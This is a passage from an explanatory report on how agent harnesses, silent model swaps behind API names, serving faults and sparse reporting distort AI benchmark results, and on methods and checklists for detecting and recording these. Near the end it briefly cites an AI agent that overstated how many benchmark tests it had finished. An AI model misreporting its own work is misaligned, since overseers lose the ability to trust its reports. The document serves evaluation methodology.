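| *Harness-Bench* | The same, without the two weakest models | 31% | 28% | 41% | Not separated |
| *When Agents Fail* | VitaBench, service requests | 86% | 3% | 11% | Not separated |
| *When Agents Fail* | Terminal-Bench 2 | 58% | 13% | 29% | Not separated |
| *When Agents Fail* | 45 SWE-bench tasks | 34% | 34% | 32% | Not separated |
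| *When Agents Fail* | ClawMark, workflows over several days | 29% | 30% | 42% | Not separated |
| *When Agents Fail* | AgentSkillOS, choosing skills and producing files | 11% | 58% | 31% | Not separated |
| *When Agents Fail* | LOCA-Bench, planning with long contexts | 9% | 67% | 23% | Not separated |
| *MedicalHarness* | Clinical calculations | 73% | 5% | 10% | 12% |
| *MedicalHarness* | Hospital and insurance websites | 73% | 10% | 9% | 8% |
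| *MedicalHarness* | Finding facts in long patient histories | 47% | 25% | 14% | 13% |
| *MedicalHarness* | Clinical data workflows | 36% | 10% | 14% | 40% |

The harness's figure is far below 88% in every other row. Averaged over its four kinds of task, *MedicalHarness* attributes 58% to the model and 12% to the harness, which appears to directly contradict Zhang and colleagues' result.

The choice of tasks explains some of the difference. *When Agents Fail* used the same four harnesses on every benchmark and the same four models on four of them, yet the harness's share ranges from 3% on VitaBench to 67% on LOCA-Bench. The harnesses' average scores are within 3 points of one another on VitaBench, while on LOCA-Bench Codex CLI averages 57% and no other harness gets above 26%.

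How much the harness matters also depends on which models are tested. In *Harness-Bench*, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B score well below the other eight models on average. Leaving them out reduces the model's share from 51% to 31%, and changing the harness then moves scores about as much as changing the model. Wang and colleagues saw a similar shift on the patient histories. The ratio of harness variance to model variance was 0.64 across all five models but 1.45 across their three main models.

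This supports a weaker version of Zhang and colleagues' claim. When models are similar in ability, the choice of harness can matter as much as the choice of model, and much more on some tasks, but the model usually matters more if their abilities differ widely.

### How much is noise?

*Harness-Bench* ran each combination only once, so its results can't show how much of the apparently large interaction would recur. Suppose a task's score had a standard deviation of 25 points from one run to the next. The average over 274 tasks would then have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, which alone would produce roughly two-thirds of the interaction among the eight stronger models. Yao and colleagues acknowledge the lack of repeated runs and give cost as the reason.

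The paper also reports a more practical test. Some of the tasks were used to pick the best harness for each model, and these choices were then compared with a single harness for all models on the remaining tasks. Matching the harness to the model changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points in either direction, even though the table of results seems to show many interactions between model and harness. The share of tasks with full credit rose by about 2.6 points.

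Repeated attempts at the same task can vary a lot. In *When Agents Fail*, MiniMax M3 in OpenCode solved an average of 63% of the 45 SWE-bench tasks per run, but it solved 82% at least once in four runs, so its results must have been mixed on at least a quarter of the tasks. If a quarter of Zhang and colleagues' 100 tasks had each had a 50% chance of being solved, the scores of a cell's two runs would typically have differed by three or four tasks. None of the nine pairs differs by more than one. Their models may have been more consistent on those tasks, but two similar runs are weak evidence that a third would score about the same.

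### What an interaction looks like in the logs

The largest interaction in *Harness-Bench* comes from Qwen3.8-27B, which scores 65.1 in the OpenCode harness, 34.3 in Nanobot and 25.9 in Goose. The Nanobot and Goose scores produce more than half of the interaction in the ten-model grid. Goose has no tool for reading text files, because the agent can do that from the command line. Qwen kept calling such a tool anyway, while other models switched to the command line. Yao and colleagues found these calls in only 33 of the 261 Goose runs they inspected, so the calls can't account for the whole gap. In some other runs, Qwen made the right decisions but never wrote the required files.

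A harness that works well for a model on one benchmark can work badly on another. In *When Agents Fail*, Kimi K2.7 solves 10.6% of the SWE-bench tasks in Codex CLI and 48.9% in OpenCode. On LOCA-Bench, its best harness is Codex CLI, where it scores 54.0%, and it scores 27.7% in OpenCode.

Wang and colleagues found that harnesses often differ in whether the agent delivers an answer at all. On the calculations and patient histories, the share of attempts with an answer varied by up to 54 percentage points between harnesses. On the questions that agents answered in every harness, scores mostly varied by only 2 to 6 points. A low score may therefore mean that the agent ran out of time or never submitted anything, in which case it is weak evidence about the model's medical knowledge.

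To find out which parts of a harness matter, they also built one with parts they could switch off. Without summaries of older steps, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's success rate on the hospital and insurance websites fell from 44% to about 5%, because the history outgrew the space available in 67 of 72 attempts. Removing the planning tool made no clear difference to Qwen's score there, but it cut the score of GPT-OSS-120B by 18 points, and that model tended to stop much earlier without a visible plan. Since nothing else in the harness changed, this is good evidence that a feature can help one model and do little for another.

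### Which rankings hold

A ranking in one harness can still be informative about another, despite the reversals Zhang and colleagues found. In the larger grids, the best model usually stays first when the harness changes. In *Harness-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol comes first in six of the seven harnesses and second in the other, while Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B take the last two places in six of the seven. In *MedicalHarness*, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B leads in all five harnesses on both the patient histories and the websites.

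Rankings in the middle of the table change much more between harnesses. Kimi-K3 ranks third of ten in OpenCode, with a score of 69.5, and ninth in Claude Code, with 60.0. On the patient histories, three different models rank second, depending on the harness.

*When Agents Fail* reports larger reversals. On the SWE-bench tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview beats MiniMax M3 by 5.6 points in Codex CLI but loses to it by 30.6 points in OpenCode. DeepSeek's score hardly changes with the harness, while MiniMax's doubles from Codex CLI to OpenCode. With 180 attempts per cell, the 30-point gap isn't noise, and nobody could have predicted it from the Codex CLI result.

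Rankings of harnesses are weaker still. Six of the seven harnesses in *Harness-Bench* are the best choice for at least one model. In *MedicalHarness*, the best harness's lead is large enough to rule out chance in only two of the 20 combinations of model and task type.

*When Agents Fail* compares each harness with the best one for the same model and benchmark, counting only attempts that finished properly. OpenCode ranks first overall, and it stays first if any one model or benchmark is left out, but second place switches between Pi CLI and Codex CLI. OpenCode also has the highest average in *Harness-Bench*, though the top five harnesses there are within a point of one another.

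### A harness that does all the work

A harness can also make different models look the same. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examined ComtradeBench, in which an agent must collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The agent must fetch every page, retry after errors, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the result. Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 on the published leaderboard. A script with no language model scored 96.8, because the harness did all those steps itself. Jev's Pokémon run did not include a control like this script.

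The scoring also hid differences, because it checked whether the submission was correctly formatted and matched the agent's own report, but not whether the records were right. Invented records scored 0.987, the same as correct ones.

The researchers then ran seven models in a harness that left every step to the model, and scored the submitted records against the true ones. The table compares the two harnesses under this corrected scoring, on a task with duplicated records. Each model attempted the task five times.

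| Model | Harness does the work | Model does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B | 1.00 | 0.00 |

In the original harness, all seven models submitted byte-for-byte identical data, so the variance due to the model was zero, and more runs or better scoring would not have changed that. A comparison in one fixed harness can't detect differences in skills that the harness doesn't require, even though it is fair in giving every model the same help.

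Leaving everything to the model also has a drawback, because the agent had to write out the entire cleaned dataset. In an intermediate harness that handled the paging and the final file, Llama 3.3 70B collected about 83% of the records. Its score of zero when it had to do everything therefore reflects trouble submitting the data more than trouble fetching it. A tester has to decide which of these skills to measure before choosing how much the harness should do.

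Less extreme harnesses may have a similar effect. *SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang et al., 2025) tested two Claude models on 146 problems about gene activity in tissue samples. Opus 4.5 led Sonnet 4.5 by 10.1 points in a simple harness and by 3.0 in Claude Code. But each score has a margin of error of 6 to 7 points, so the narrowing could be due to chance.

### Do weaker models depend more on the harness?

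Epoch AI thought in 2025 that the harness matters less for stronger models, and the results in *Harness-Bench* mostly support this. Models with higher average scores tended to vary less between harnesses, with a rank correlation of −0.76 (−1 would mean a perfect inverse relationship). ComtradeBench shows an extreme case of this pattern. The harness that did everything raised the weakest models' scores from 0 to 1 and left the strongest models' scores unchanged.

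*When Agents Fail* reports a clear counterexample. On LOCA-Bench, MiniMax M3, the model with the highest average, scores between 12.7% and 87.0% depending on the harness, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the weakest, scores between 8.7% and 36.3%. On CORE-Bench, too, the strongest model gained the most from Claude Code.

These results are compatible if harnesses help in different ways. A harness that does part of the task helps the models that couldn't do that part themselves, while one that provides a powerful tool, or more room to work, may help most when the model is good enough to use it. None of the large grids separates these two kinds of help.

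None of the four main grids, from the three-by-three one to *Harness-Bench*, includes a Claude or Gemini model. Several include Claude Code and Codex, but they run Claude Code only with other companies' models. Only *Harness-Bench* and *MedicalHarness* run Codex with a GPT model, and the one in *MedicalHarness* is open-weight. No experiment on this scale has therefore measured how much of the gap between the leading Claude, GPT and Gemini agents comes from their harnesses.

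## When the model behind a name changes

A crossed experiment works only if the model stays the same across harnesses. Researchers can ensure this when they run an open-weight model themselves. They usually can't when they test the leading closed models, because they send requests to a company's servers under a model name and get only text back. The company can point the name at another model, send some requests to a weaker one, introduce a fault or change a default setting. A long streamed run is especially at risk because it may call the same name for months.

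### A redirected date

In early May 2025, Google released an updated preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro with a name ending in "05-06". Developers were already using a preview whose name ended in "03-25", and many assumed that the date identified a fixed snapshot. Google wrote in its announcement, quoted by 9to5Google, that the earlier version "now points to the most recent version (05-06)". In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a protest thread on Google's forum, a developer confirmed this by posting the log of a request to the March name, where the reply listed the May version as its model.

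Google announced the redirect along with the new model, so the thread's word "silent" is a little unfair. But developers had no advance notice. Google reserves the right to change previews, as one reply pointed out, but evaluators often have to use them because the stable versions come out much later.

After the redirect, a score labelled "03-25" could belong to either model, depending on the day of the test and whether the tester was paying. Google redirected only the paid preview, and a log in *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025) shows that the free experimental version still returned its own name on 7 May. According to the protest thread, the maintainers of Aider, a coding tool with its own leaderboard, had found a mistake in their cost figures for the March model and could no longer correct it.

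A redirect is worse than a shutdown for a run in progress. If Google had shut the old model down, the harness would have received an error and the operator would have known where the old model's run ended. After a redirect, the harness keeps running and the new model continues from the old one's notes and position in the game, so the final result can't be attributed to either model alone.

Joel Zhang's first Gemini run through Pokémon Blue, which also ended that May, was probably not affected by this, because the project grew out of the release of the experimental version, whose name Google had not redirected. The stream's page, Gemini Plays Pokemon, lists the 05-06 preview as the model for the second run, which began on 17 May. According to a reply in *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, Google later redirected that name too, to the general name "gemini-2.5-pro".

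### Two models behind Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse. If they flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and that users would be told.

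The average fallback rate across all users is a poor guide to the rate on a particular benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, about a fifth of Fable 5's trials included a fallback. The share would probably have been much higher on a biology benchmark, because at launch most biology and chemistry requests went to Opus.

The effect on a score also depends on how the tester accesses the model. The table combines information from Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* and its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

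| Access to Fable 5 | What happens to a flagged request | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude apps and Claude Code, default settings | An Opus model answers, and the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back | A mixture of two models |
| API, default settings | The API returns a refusal in the format of a normal reply | Fable 5 alone, with refusals probably counted as failures |
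| API with fallbacks switched on | An Opus model answers, and later requests in that conversation can go straight to it for about an hour | A mixture of two models |

At the speed of qingze's Pokémon session, an agent takes about 300 turns in an hour, so one flagged turn could mean that the weaker model handles a sizeable part of a run. The classifiers also check files and search results, so an agent can trigger a fallback just by opening a document that they flag.

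When Fable 5 returned on 1 July after its suspension, it had a new classifier that flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 coding scores from early June and from July may therefore reflect different amounts of work by Opus 4.8.

One of the original safeguards would have been much harder to notice. For requests about developing advanced language models, the system would keep using Fable 5 but make it less effective, for example by altering the prompt, without telling the user, according to Anthropic's text in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Someone testing whether the model could do AI research might have measured a deliberately weakened version while every log entry was labelled "Fable 5". Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic backed down soon after the release, after researchers protested.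 Willison, in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's promise that these requests too would "visibly fall back to Opus 4.8".

### Faults that come and go

A company can also serve the right model badly. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs from August and September 2025. One sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of requests from 5 August and 16% in the worst hour of 31 August, after a routine load-balancing change made it worse. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The third sometimes made the system drop the most likely next token.

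The routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent back there. In an agent evaluation, this would leave most runs clean and a few bad almost throughout. If 16% of turns had instead gone wrong at random, each 50-turn run would have had about eight bad turns. A tester with three runs per model would probably have attributed the difference between runs to luck.

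Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake and the tests were too noisy. The company began to investigate in late August, after user complaints increased. An outsider with only a few runs would have had little chance of finding the cause.

Such incidents still occur. In a status notice from 27 October 2026, *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance*, OpenAI said it was investigating a potential problem with that model on its API.

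### The same product with less effort

Settings can change even while the model and its servers stay the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints in spring 2026 to three changes in the company's products:

| Dates | Change | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Default reasoning effort in Claude Code lowered from high to medium | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
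| 26 March to 10 April | A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| 16 to 20 April | An instruction limited the text between tool calls to 25 words | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

None of this affected the API, so a tester who called Opus 4.6 directly got the same behaviour throughout. One who ran it in Claude Code with default settings got less reasoning in late March than in February. The harness had changed, not the model, but a leaderboard would have listed runs from both months as "Claude Code with Opus 4.6".

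The word limit lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on one of Anthropic's evaluations by 3%. It applied for the first four days after Opus 4.7's release, when people were most eager to test the model. After the fixes, Claude Code's default effort was "xhigh" for Opus 4.7 and "high" for the other models, so a comparison at default settings let the newest model reason more.

### One model, many providers

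Many companies host the same open-weight model. To test how much the host matters, Epoch AI ran five open models, including GLM-4.6, Qwen3 and gpt-oss-120B, through many providers on the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond. It kept everything else constant and averaged four runs. Every model's score varied with the provider.

Some of the errors were easy to see. Providers rejected requests because of rate limits, or took longer than the ten minutes allowed. Others could pass for poor performance by the model:

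- Some providers returned empty answers, or cut answers off before they reached the length limit.
- Some allowed shorter answers than they advertised. Others had limits too low for the test, since gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for it.
- Occasionally a model repeated part of its answer until it ran out of space.
- Amazon Bedrock did not receive the right effort setting for gpt-oss from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. The model therefore performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

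The test probably exaggerates the effect on published scores. Epoch AI retried each question up to three times after an error and then counted it as wrong, which it would not normally do on its own benchmarking site. The providers' ranking is also uncertain, because scores on a test this small can vary by several points between identical runs.

The interface can also affect scores. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports that scores on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, differ by 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one that most providers imitate.

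### Early or reliable

Epoch AI also found that providers served GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, noticeably less well than established models such as Qwen3. One new model isn't much evidence, but Epoch AI says other releases have followed the same pattern, with bugs that providers fix over time.

Readers most want a result in the first few days, when the provider's setup is least reliable. Those first scores can shape a model's reputation for months, especially if nobody repeats the test. METR spends one to two weeks on each evaluation, partly to find problems with the setup, so some of the delay makes the result more reliable.

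An evaluator can use the developer's own API as a reference and check whether other providers match it. This often isn't possible with private tasks, because the developer's API may offer weaker data protection. The developer's API can also be less reliable than a third party's. At the peak of the 2025 bug, Anthropic misrouted 16% of Sonnet 4 requests overall, but the share never rose above 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

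Waiting doesn't fully solve the problem either, because Sonnet 4 had been out for more than two months when the bug appeared. A sensible compromise is to publish the early score as provisional and rerun a sample of the tasks a few weeks later. If the sample scores about the same, the evaluator can drop the "provisional" label without paying for a second full test.

### What names and logs can catch

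The simplest precaution is to request a dated snapshot instead of an alias. This protects against ordinary updates, but the protection depends on the provider's policy, as the Gemini case shows. Requesting a snapshot does not address serving faults or safeguards.

Evaluators should therefore log the model name in each reply as well as the one they requested. This would have revealed the Gemini redirect on the first call. For Fable 5, the reply includes the name of the model that answered, and a separate list records each attempt. Inspect, the evaluation software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), supports this. It lets testers choose the fallback models and records an unanswered refusal separately.

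If an answer is streamed and the classifier stops Fable 5 partway through, the opening message has already named Fable 5, as Anthropic explains. A harness that logs only that message will attribute text that Opus wrote to Fable 5.

A change to a model can't be detected from logged names if the name stays the same. All three bugs of 2025 happened under the correct name, and the hidden weakening of Fable 5 would too. A dishonest reseller can also put any name it likes in the reply.

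### Repeating a small test

To catch model changes behind an unchanged name, an evaluator can run a small fixed test before a long run, at intervals during it and afterwards. An ordinary benchmark will do. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, estimate that asking GPT-4.1 the same 100 algebra questions every hour would cost $332 a year, or about 90 cents a day. That is too much for someone who monitors hundreds of models, but little compared with the cost of a long agent run. However, such a test can miss small changes.

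Their own method costs 14 cents a year and is more sensitive. Before a model produces a token, it calculates a probability for every candidate, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. The method sends the single letter "x" many times, asks for one token and averages these values in two periods. If $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the averages for token $i$, and $n$ is the number of different tokens, the size of the change is

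$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

The values fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the test shuffles the samples between the two periods many times to see how often chance produces an $S$ this large. The test can detect a single step of extra training.

For more than four months, the researchers checked 189 API endpoints (each a model served by one provider) every hour and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. None of the suspected changes were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 were on open-weight models. No provider confirmed a change, and two that the researchers contacted replied that they couldn't share details.

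Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter return these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes without them. The tester looks for prompts on which the model's two most likely tokens are almost exactly tied. With randomness turned down to zero, the original model still switches between the two, but after even a slight change it usually settles on one. In 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints changed. Together AI's public changelog confirms one case, in which the company had redirected an older Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. The method fails if the provider hides the model's reasoning, because the tester can't see the first token.

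Both methods detect that something has changed, but not what changed or whether it matters. New server software can trigger them without affecting any score. Comparing the output with a trusted copy of the model can give a more specific answer, but it also produces false alarms. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show that two existing text-based tests wrongly report a different model in 67% and 53% of cases when an honest provider adds its own system prompt. Their alternative offers the model several equivalent tools, such as three calendar services, and records which it picks. It was wrong in 7% of cases, though they tried it on only five small models.

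Faults that affect only a few requests are the hardest to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026), a method for finding providers that secretly send some requests to another model, addresses the problem that no single response can reveal the swap. Bugs that affect only some requests pose the same problem. The monitoring with tied tokens sent at most 15 requests a day to each endpoint. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, the rate in early August 2025, all 15 would have reached the right one on about 89% of days.

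## What a report must record for a comparison to hold

Logged model names and a small repeated test help establish which model produced a result. To compare that result with another, a reader also needs to know the harness, the dates, the number of attempts and how broadly the conclusion is meant to apply. In 2026, researchers published two main proposals for recording these details: the Harness Card for agents, and VERSIO-AI for studies of language models in general. A report on a streamed run needs parts of both, plus some details that neither includes.

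### The seven layers of the Harness Card

Zhang and colleagues want every agent benchmark result to come with a Harness Card, a short form that describes the harness in seven layers. The table gives the main fields and the entries for H3, the fullest of the three harnesses in their grid.

| Layer | What to record | Entry for H3 |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Where the agent runs, file and network access, time and step limits | Sealed-off container; 50 steps of up to 120 seconds |
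| Tool | The tools, their descriptions and their error messages | Only tools relevant to the task; short descriptions; structured errors |
| Context | Size limit, summaries, retrieval, lasting memory | 32,000 tokens; summaries of old steps; retrieves the five most relevant |
| Scheduling | The loop, retries, stopping rule | Three attempts after an error; can go back three saved states |
| Observability | Logs, and whether anyone can audit a failure later | Full traces; keeps ten saved states |
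| Verification | Checks on the model's output | Self-checks, output validation, detection of anomalies |
| Governance | Permissions and points where a human must approve | A list of allowed tools |

Cards for the two Pokémon streams of April 2025 would have listed Gemini's minimap under context and Claude's navigation tool under tools, so readers could have quickly seen how the two models' equipment differed. But the cards would not have shown that Gemini's pathfinder was added only four days before Gemini earned its fifth badge. Baltes and Treude (2026), in *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering*, point out that the card omits the harness version, the date of the experiment and the cost.

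The harness version matters because harnesses change often. Baltes and Treude cite a test of 35 releases of Qwen Code, a coding agent, all with the same model. The number of tokens per task rose from about 391,000 to nearly 668,000, but the agent solved no more tasks. The same test found that five harnesses had between 1.5 and 18 releases a week.

Few researchers report which version of a harness they used. Baltes and Treude audited 325 experiments with coding agents in peer-reviewed papers from 2025 and 2026. Of these, 15 gave the exact version of every harness, five gave dates and 31 provided complete traces, while 238 gave a version for every model. Language models did most of the annotation, but the two that worked independently never disagreed about dates and rarely disagreed about harness versions. The audit didn't examine linked code, which may contain some of the missing versions.

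The card also doesn't include enough detail to rebuild a harness. Zhang and colleagues needed a 25-row table to describe their three harnesses, so publishing the code is better where possible.

### VERSIO-AI's thirteen items

VERSIO-AI, the checklist that Gringras and Salahshoor propose, is mostly about the model and the claim. Its items fall into four blocks:

| Block | Items |
|---|---|
| Model | 1. Exact identifier; 2. Provider and access method; 3. Test dates |
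| Context for the claim | 4. Model tier and the reason for choosing it; 5. Declared capability frame; 6. What the model is compared with |
| Configuration | 7. Reasoning mode; 8. Reasoning effort; 9. Tools and retrieval; 10. Scaffold; 11. Prompting |
| Evaluation | 12. Sampling settings and number of runs; 13. Whether the conclusion fits the evidence |

The "capability frame" in Item 5 is the group of systems the paper makes claims about, such as the frontier or one cheaper tier. A paper that tested only GPT-5.4 mini and described its result as a finding about the frontier would fail this item.

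Gringras and Salahshoor call Items 1, 5 and 7 the "Core 3" and suggest that journals reject a paper without review if any of them is missing. These three would take about 500 characters. But under the checklist's separate specification, journals would reject papers that lack Item 1 or Item 3, and the two researchers have not yet reconciled the rules. This version of the checklist is a proposal with a 60-day comment period.

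For agents, the rule with the date is better, because the date helps identify the model behind a redirected name such as Google's "03-25" preview. Neither rule covers the harness, so a report on GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3 could meet both without naming the harness, even though it changed the score by 36 to 60 points. The checklist is meant for simpler tests of a named model on an applied task, so an agent study also needs Items 9 and 10.

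### How long a claim stays current

A reader can't tell from a complete record alone whether the conclusion still holds. Iacono proposes a framework based on "claim currency", the extent to which the evidence still supports a conclusion after models and the systems around them have changed. Claims in the same paper can become outdated at different speeds, so Iacono would update individual claims rather than whole papers.

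The table applies Iacono's four types of claim to public evaluations.

| Type of claim | Example | How quickly it ages |
|---|---|---|
| Current capability or ranking | Gemini is further through Pokémon than Claude | Quickly; a new model or a major harness change can reverse it |
| Behaviour of a deployed system | A fifth of Fable 5's Terminal-Bench trials included a fallback | Quickly, when the product or its safeguards change |
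| Error patterns | An agent records its own misclicks as software errors | Varies; a pattern can persist even as scores rise |
| Effects on people and institutions | Viewers donate less to a second AI fundraiser | Often slowly |

These types are a guide for deciding what to recheck. Iacono has not tested them as expiry dates.

The framework has six practices. Authors state which type of claim they are making and publish "Model Facts", a list that includes the exact model, dates, settings, number of repetitions and, where relevant, cost. When a journal accepts the paper, they add a note on newer models and the conclusions those models might affect. They choose in advance a small set of cases for testing a successor model. They keep the original analysis and publish any update as a new, dated version. They also set a trigger for the next review and write results in the past tense with a date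 and configuration.

The small set of cases, which Iacono calls a sentinel bridge, would suit long games. An operator could save the game at the entrance to Mt. Moon, outside the fourth gym, in Silph Co. and in Victory Road, then start each new Claude from those four points. This would take much less time than a full playthrough. But these are the places where past models had trouble, and a new model might get stuck somewhere else. Iacono also notes that nobody knows yet how well small bridges predict the result of a full rerun.

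The three proposals overlap less than one might expect:

| | Harness Card | VERSIO-AI | Iacono's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Test dates | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Parts of the harness | Seven layers | A few items | A few fields |
| Harness version | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Number of runs | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Cost | Not listed | Not listed | Where relevant |
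| Human help during the run | Approval points only | Not listed | Not listed |
| Scope of the conclusion | Not listed | Yes | Yes |

### A procedure for streamed runs

The operator does most of the work before the stream starts. They request a dated snapshot of the model, set the harness to log the model name in every reply, and decide how to treat fallbacks. They give the harness a version number and a public changelog that dates every change. They also announce how many attempts there will be and when each will stop.

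*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) separates the record of a harness release from the record of a run's start. The harness's author writes the release record, a changelog entry, once per version. A run record is needed whenever the model, settings or instructions differ from that release's defaults. A stream that gives the same harness a new model therefore needs only a new run record.

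Nobody changes the harness during the run unless the model is truly stuck, in which case the operator fixes the harness and restarts. This exception comes from Joel Zhang's second Gemini run. His page, Gemini Plays Pokemon, warns that it could take weeks to be sure the model is stuck. If a restart would cost too much, the operator can make the fix, continue the run, and report the stretches before and after the fix as results for two different agents.

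The same page shows why the changelog has to be exact. It describes the run that began on 22 May as identical to the one it replaced apart from "minor harness improvements", but also says that there were no changes to prompts or tooling. The second statement may have been written for the earlier start on 17 May, and dated entries would show whether it was.

For every model call, the harness records the number of button presses, the input and output tokens, the cost and the time. It also counts frames where the game allows it, as *SpeedrunBench* does, because step counts alone are hard to compare.

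Each human intervention should go into a public log with the time, the reason and the exact words. Zhang's page says that he gave Gemini only one specific hint in the first run, but that doesn't count his instruction to stay on one floor of the Rocket Hideout. He may not have considered that a hint, and a log would let viewers decide for themselves. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends reporting how often people intervened, any interruptions and any deletion of the agent's memory. It also recommends reporting separately what an agent attempted, what it completed and what somebody outside verified. That would have caught the AI Village agent that claimed to have finished more than 50 benchmark tests.

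Afterwards, the operator reports every attempt, including failures and runs that a fault ended early. A run used to develop the harness can still be worth showing if it is clearly labeled. For example, Google's *Gemini 2.5* report labels the first of the two Pokémon Blue runs in its chart as the development run.

The result itself then fits in a few lines. With invented details, it might read:

> Model X (snapshot of 14 September 2026) ran in harness 2.3, which did not change during the runs. Of the five attempts, two finished, after 61,000 and 74,000 presses. Two reached the limit of 100,000 presses, and a harness fault ended the other at 12,000. A human intervened once. The last test was on 9 October 2026.

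The "last tested" date belongs next to the score wherever the score appears. A leaderboard's "last updated" date is no substitute, because it changes when the maintainers add a new model, even if they haven't rerun the others for a year.

Operators may not keep recording all of this by hand. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) found omissions in its sample but no false statements. It recommends having the evaluation software write out the details automatically, which would be easy on a stream because the harness already has most of them.

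### Splitting a gain with an anchor run

When both the model and the harness have changed since the last result, an anchor run, in which the old model runs in the new harness, shows how much the new harness helps the old model. Suppose an old model needed 60,000 button presses to earn four badges, and a new model in a new harness needs 15,000. In the anchor run, the old model needs 40,000.

| | Old harness | New harness |
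|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 60,000 | 40,000 (anchor run) |
| **New model** | Not tested | 15,000 |

The new agent is four times as fast, which is the product of two gains. The new harness made the old model 1.5 times as fast (60,000 / 40,000), and in that harness the new model is about 2.7 times as fast as the old one (40,000 / 15,000).

It is tempting to conclude that the new harness also makes the new model 1.5 times as fast, but the empty cell could hold almost anything:

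- If the new model needs 22,500 presses in the old harness, the harness speeds up both models by the same factor.
- If it needs 15,000, the harness does nothing for the new model, which is four times as fast as the old one even without it.
- If it needs 45,000, the harness makes the new model three times as fast, and in the old harness the new model is only 1.3 times as fast as the old one.

The anchor run is the same in all three cases, so it can't detect an interaction. A claim about the harness's effect on the new model therefore requires the fourth cell.

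Whether there is an interaction also depends on the scale. In the first case, there is no interaction in factors, which are equal, but there is one in differences, because the harness saves the old model 20,000 presses and the new one only 7,500. For speeds, factors usually make more sense, because a slow model has more presses to save. The report should record which scale it uses.

Chance is a more immediate problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs in the PokéAgent Challenge differed by a factor of three even though nothing had changed between them. A single anchor run that came out at 40,000 might therefore come out at 60,000 if repeated, and the harness would then seem to make no difference. Several short anchor runs from saved games are probably better than one long one.

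METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) contains a real example. METR was moving from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, and was also enlarging its set of tasks. It ran five models on the old tasks in both systems:

| Model | Time horizon in Vivaria | Time horizon in Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
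| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

Judged by Sonnet 4.5 alone, the move from Vivaria would seem to raise time horizons by a third, but judged by o3 alone, it would seem to lower them by a sixth. The margins of error are wide, but a task-by-task comparison found that GPT-4o and o3 did score higher in Vivaria. METR considers this reasonable evidence that those two models were somewhat sensitive to the harness.

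METR also ran o3 on the new tasks, where it reached 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect. Switching from Vivaria to Inspect therefore lowered o3's result by 16 minutes on the old tasks and raised it by 3 on the new ones. The 3-minute gain is far too small to mean anything, but an anchor run on one set of tasks clearly can't be relied on to show the effect of a switch on another.

The old model also has to be available. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because providers had withdrawn some of the others. For two models, it ran the new tasks in the old software before the providers retired those models. An operator who expects to change the harness should likewise run the anchor before the old model is retired.

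### Runs that a new release cuts short

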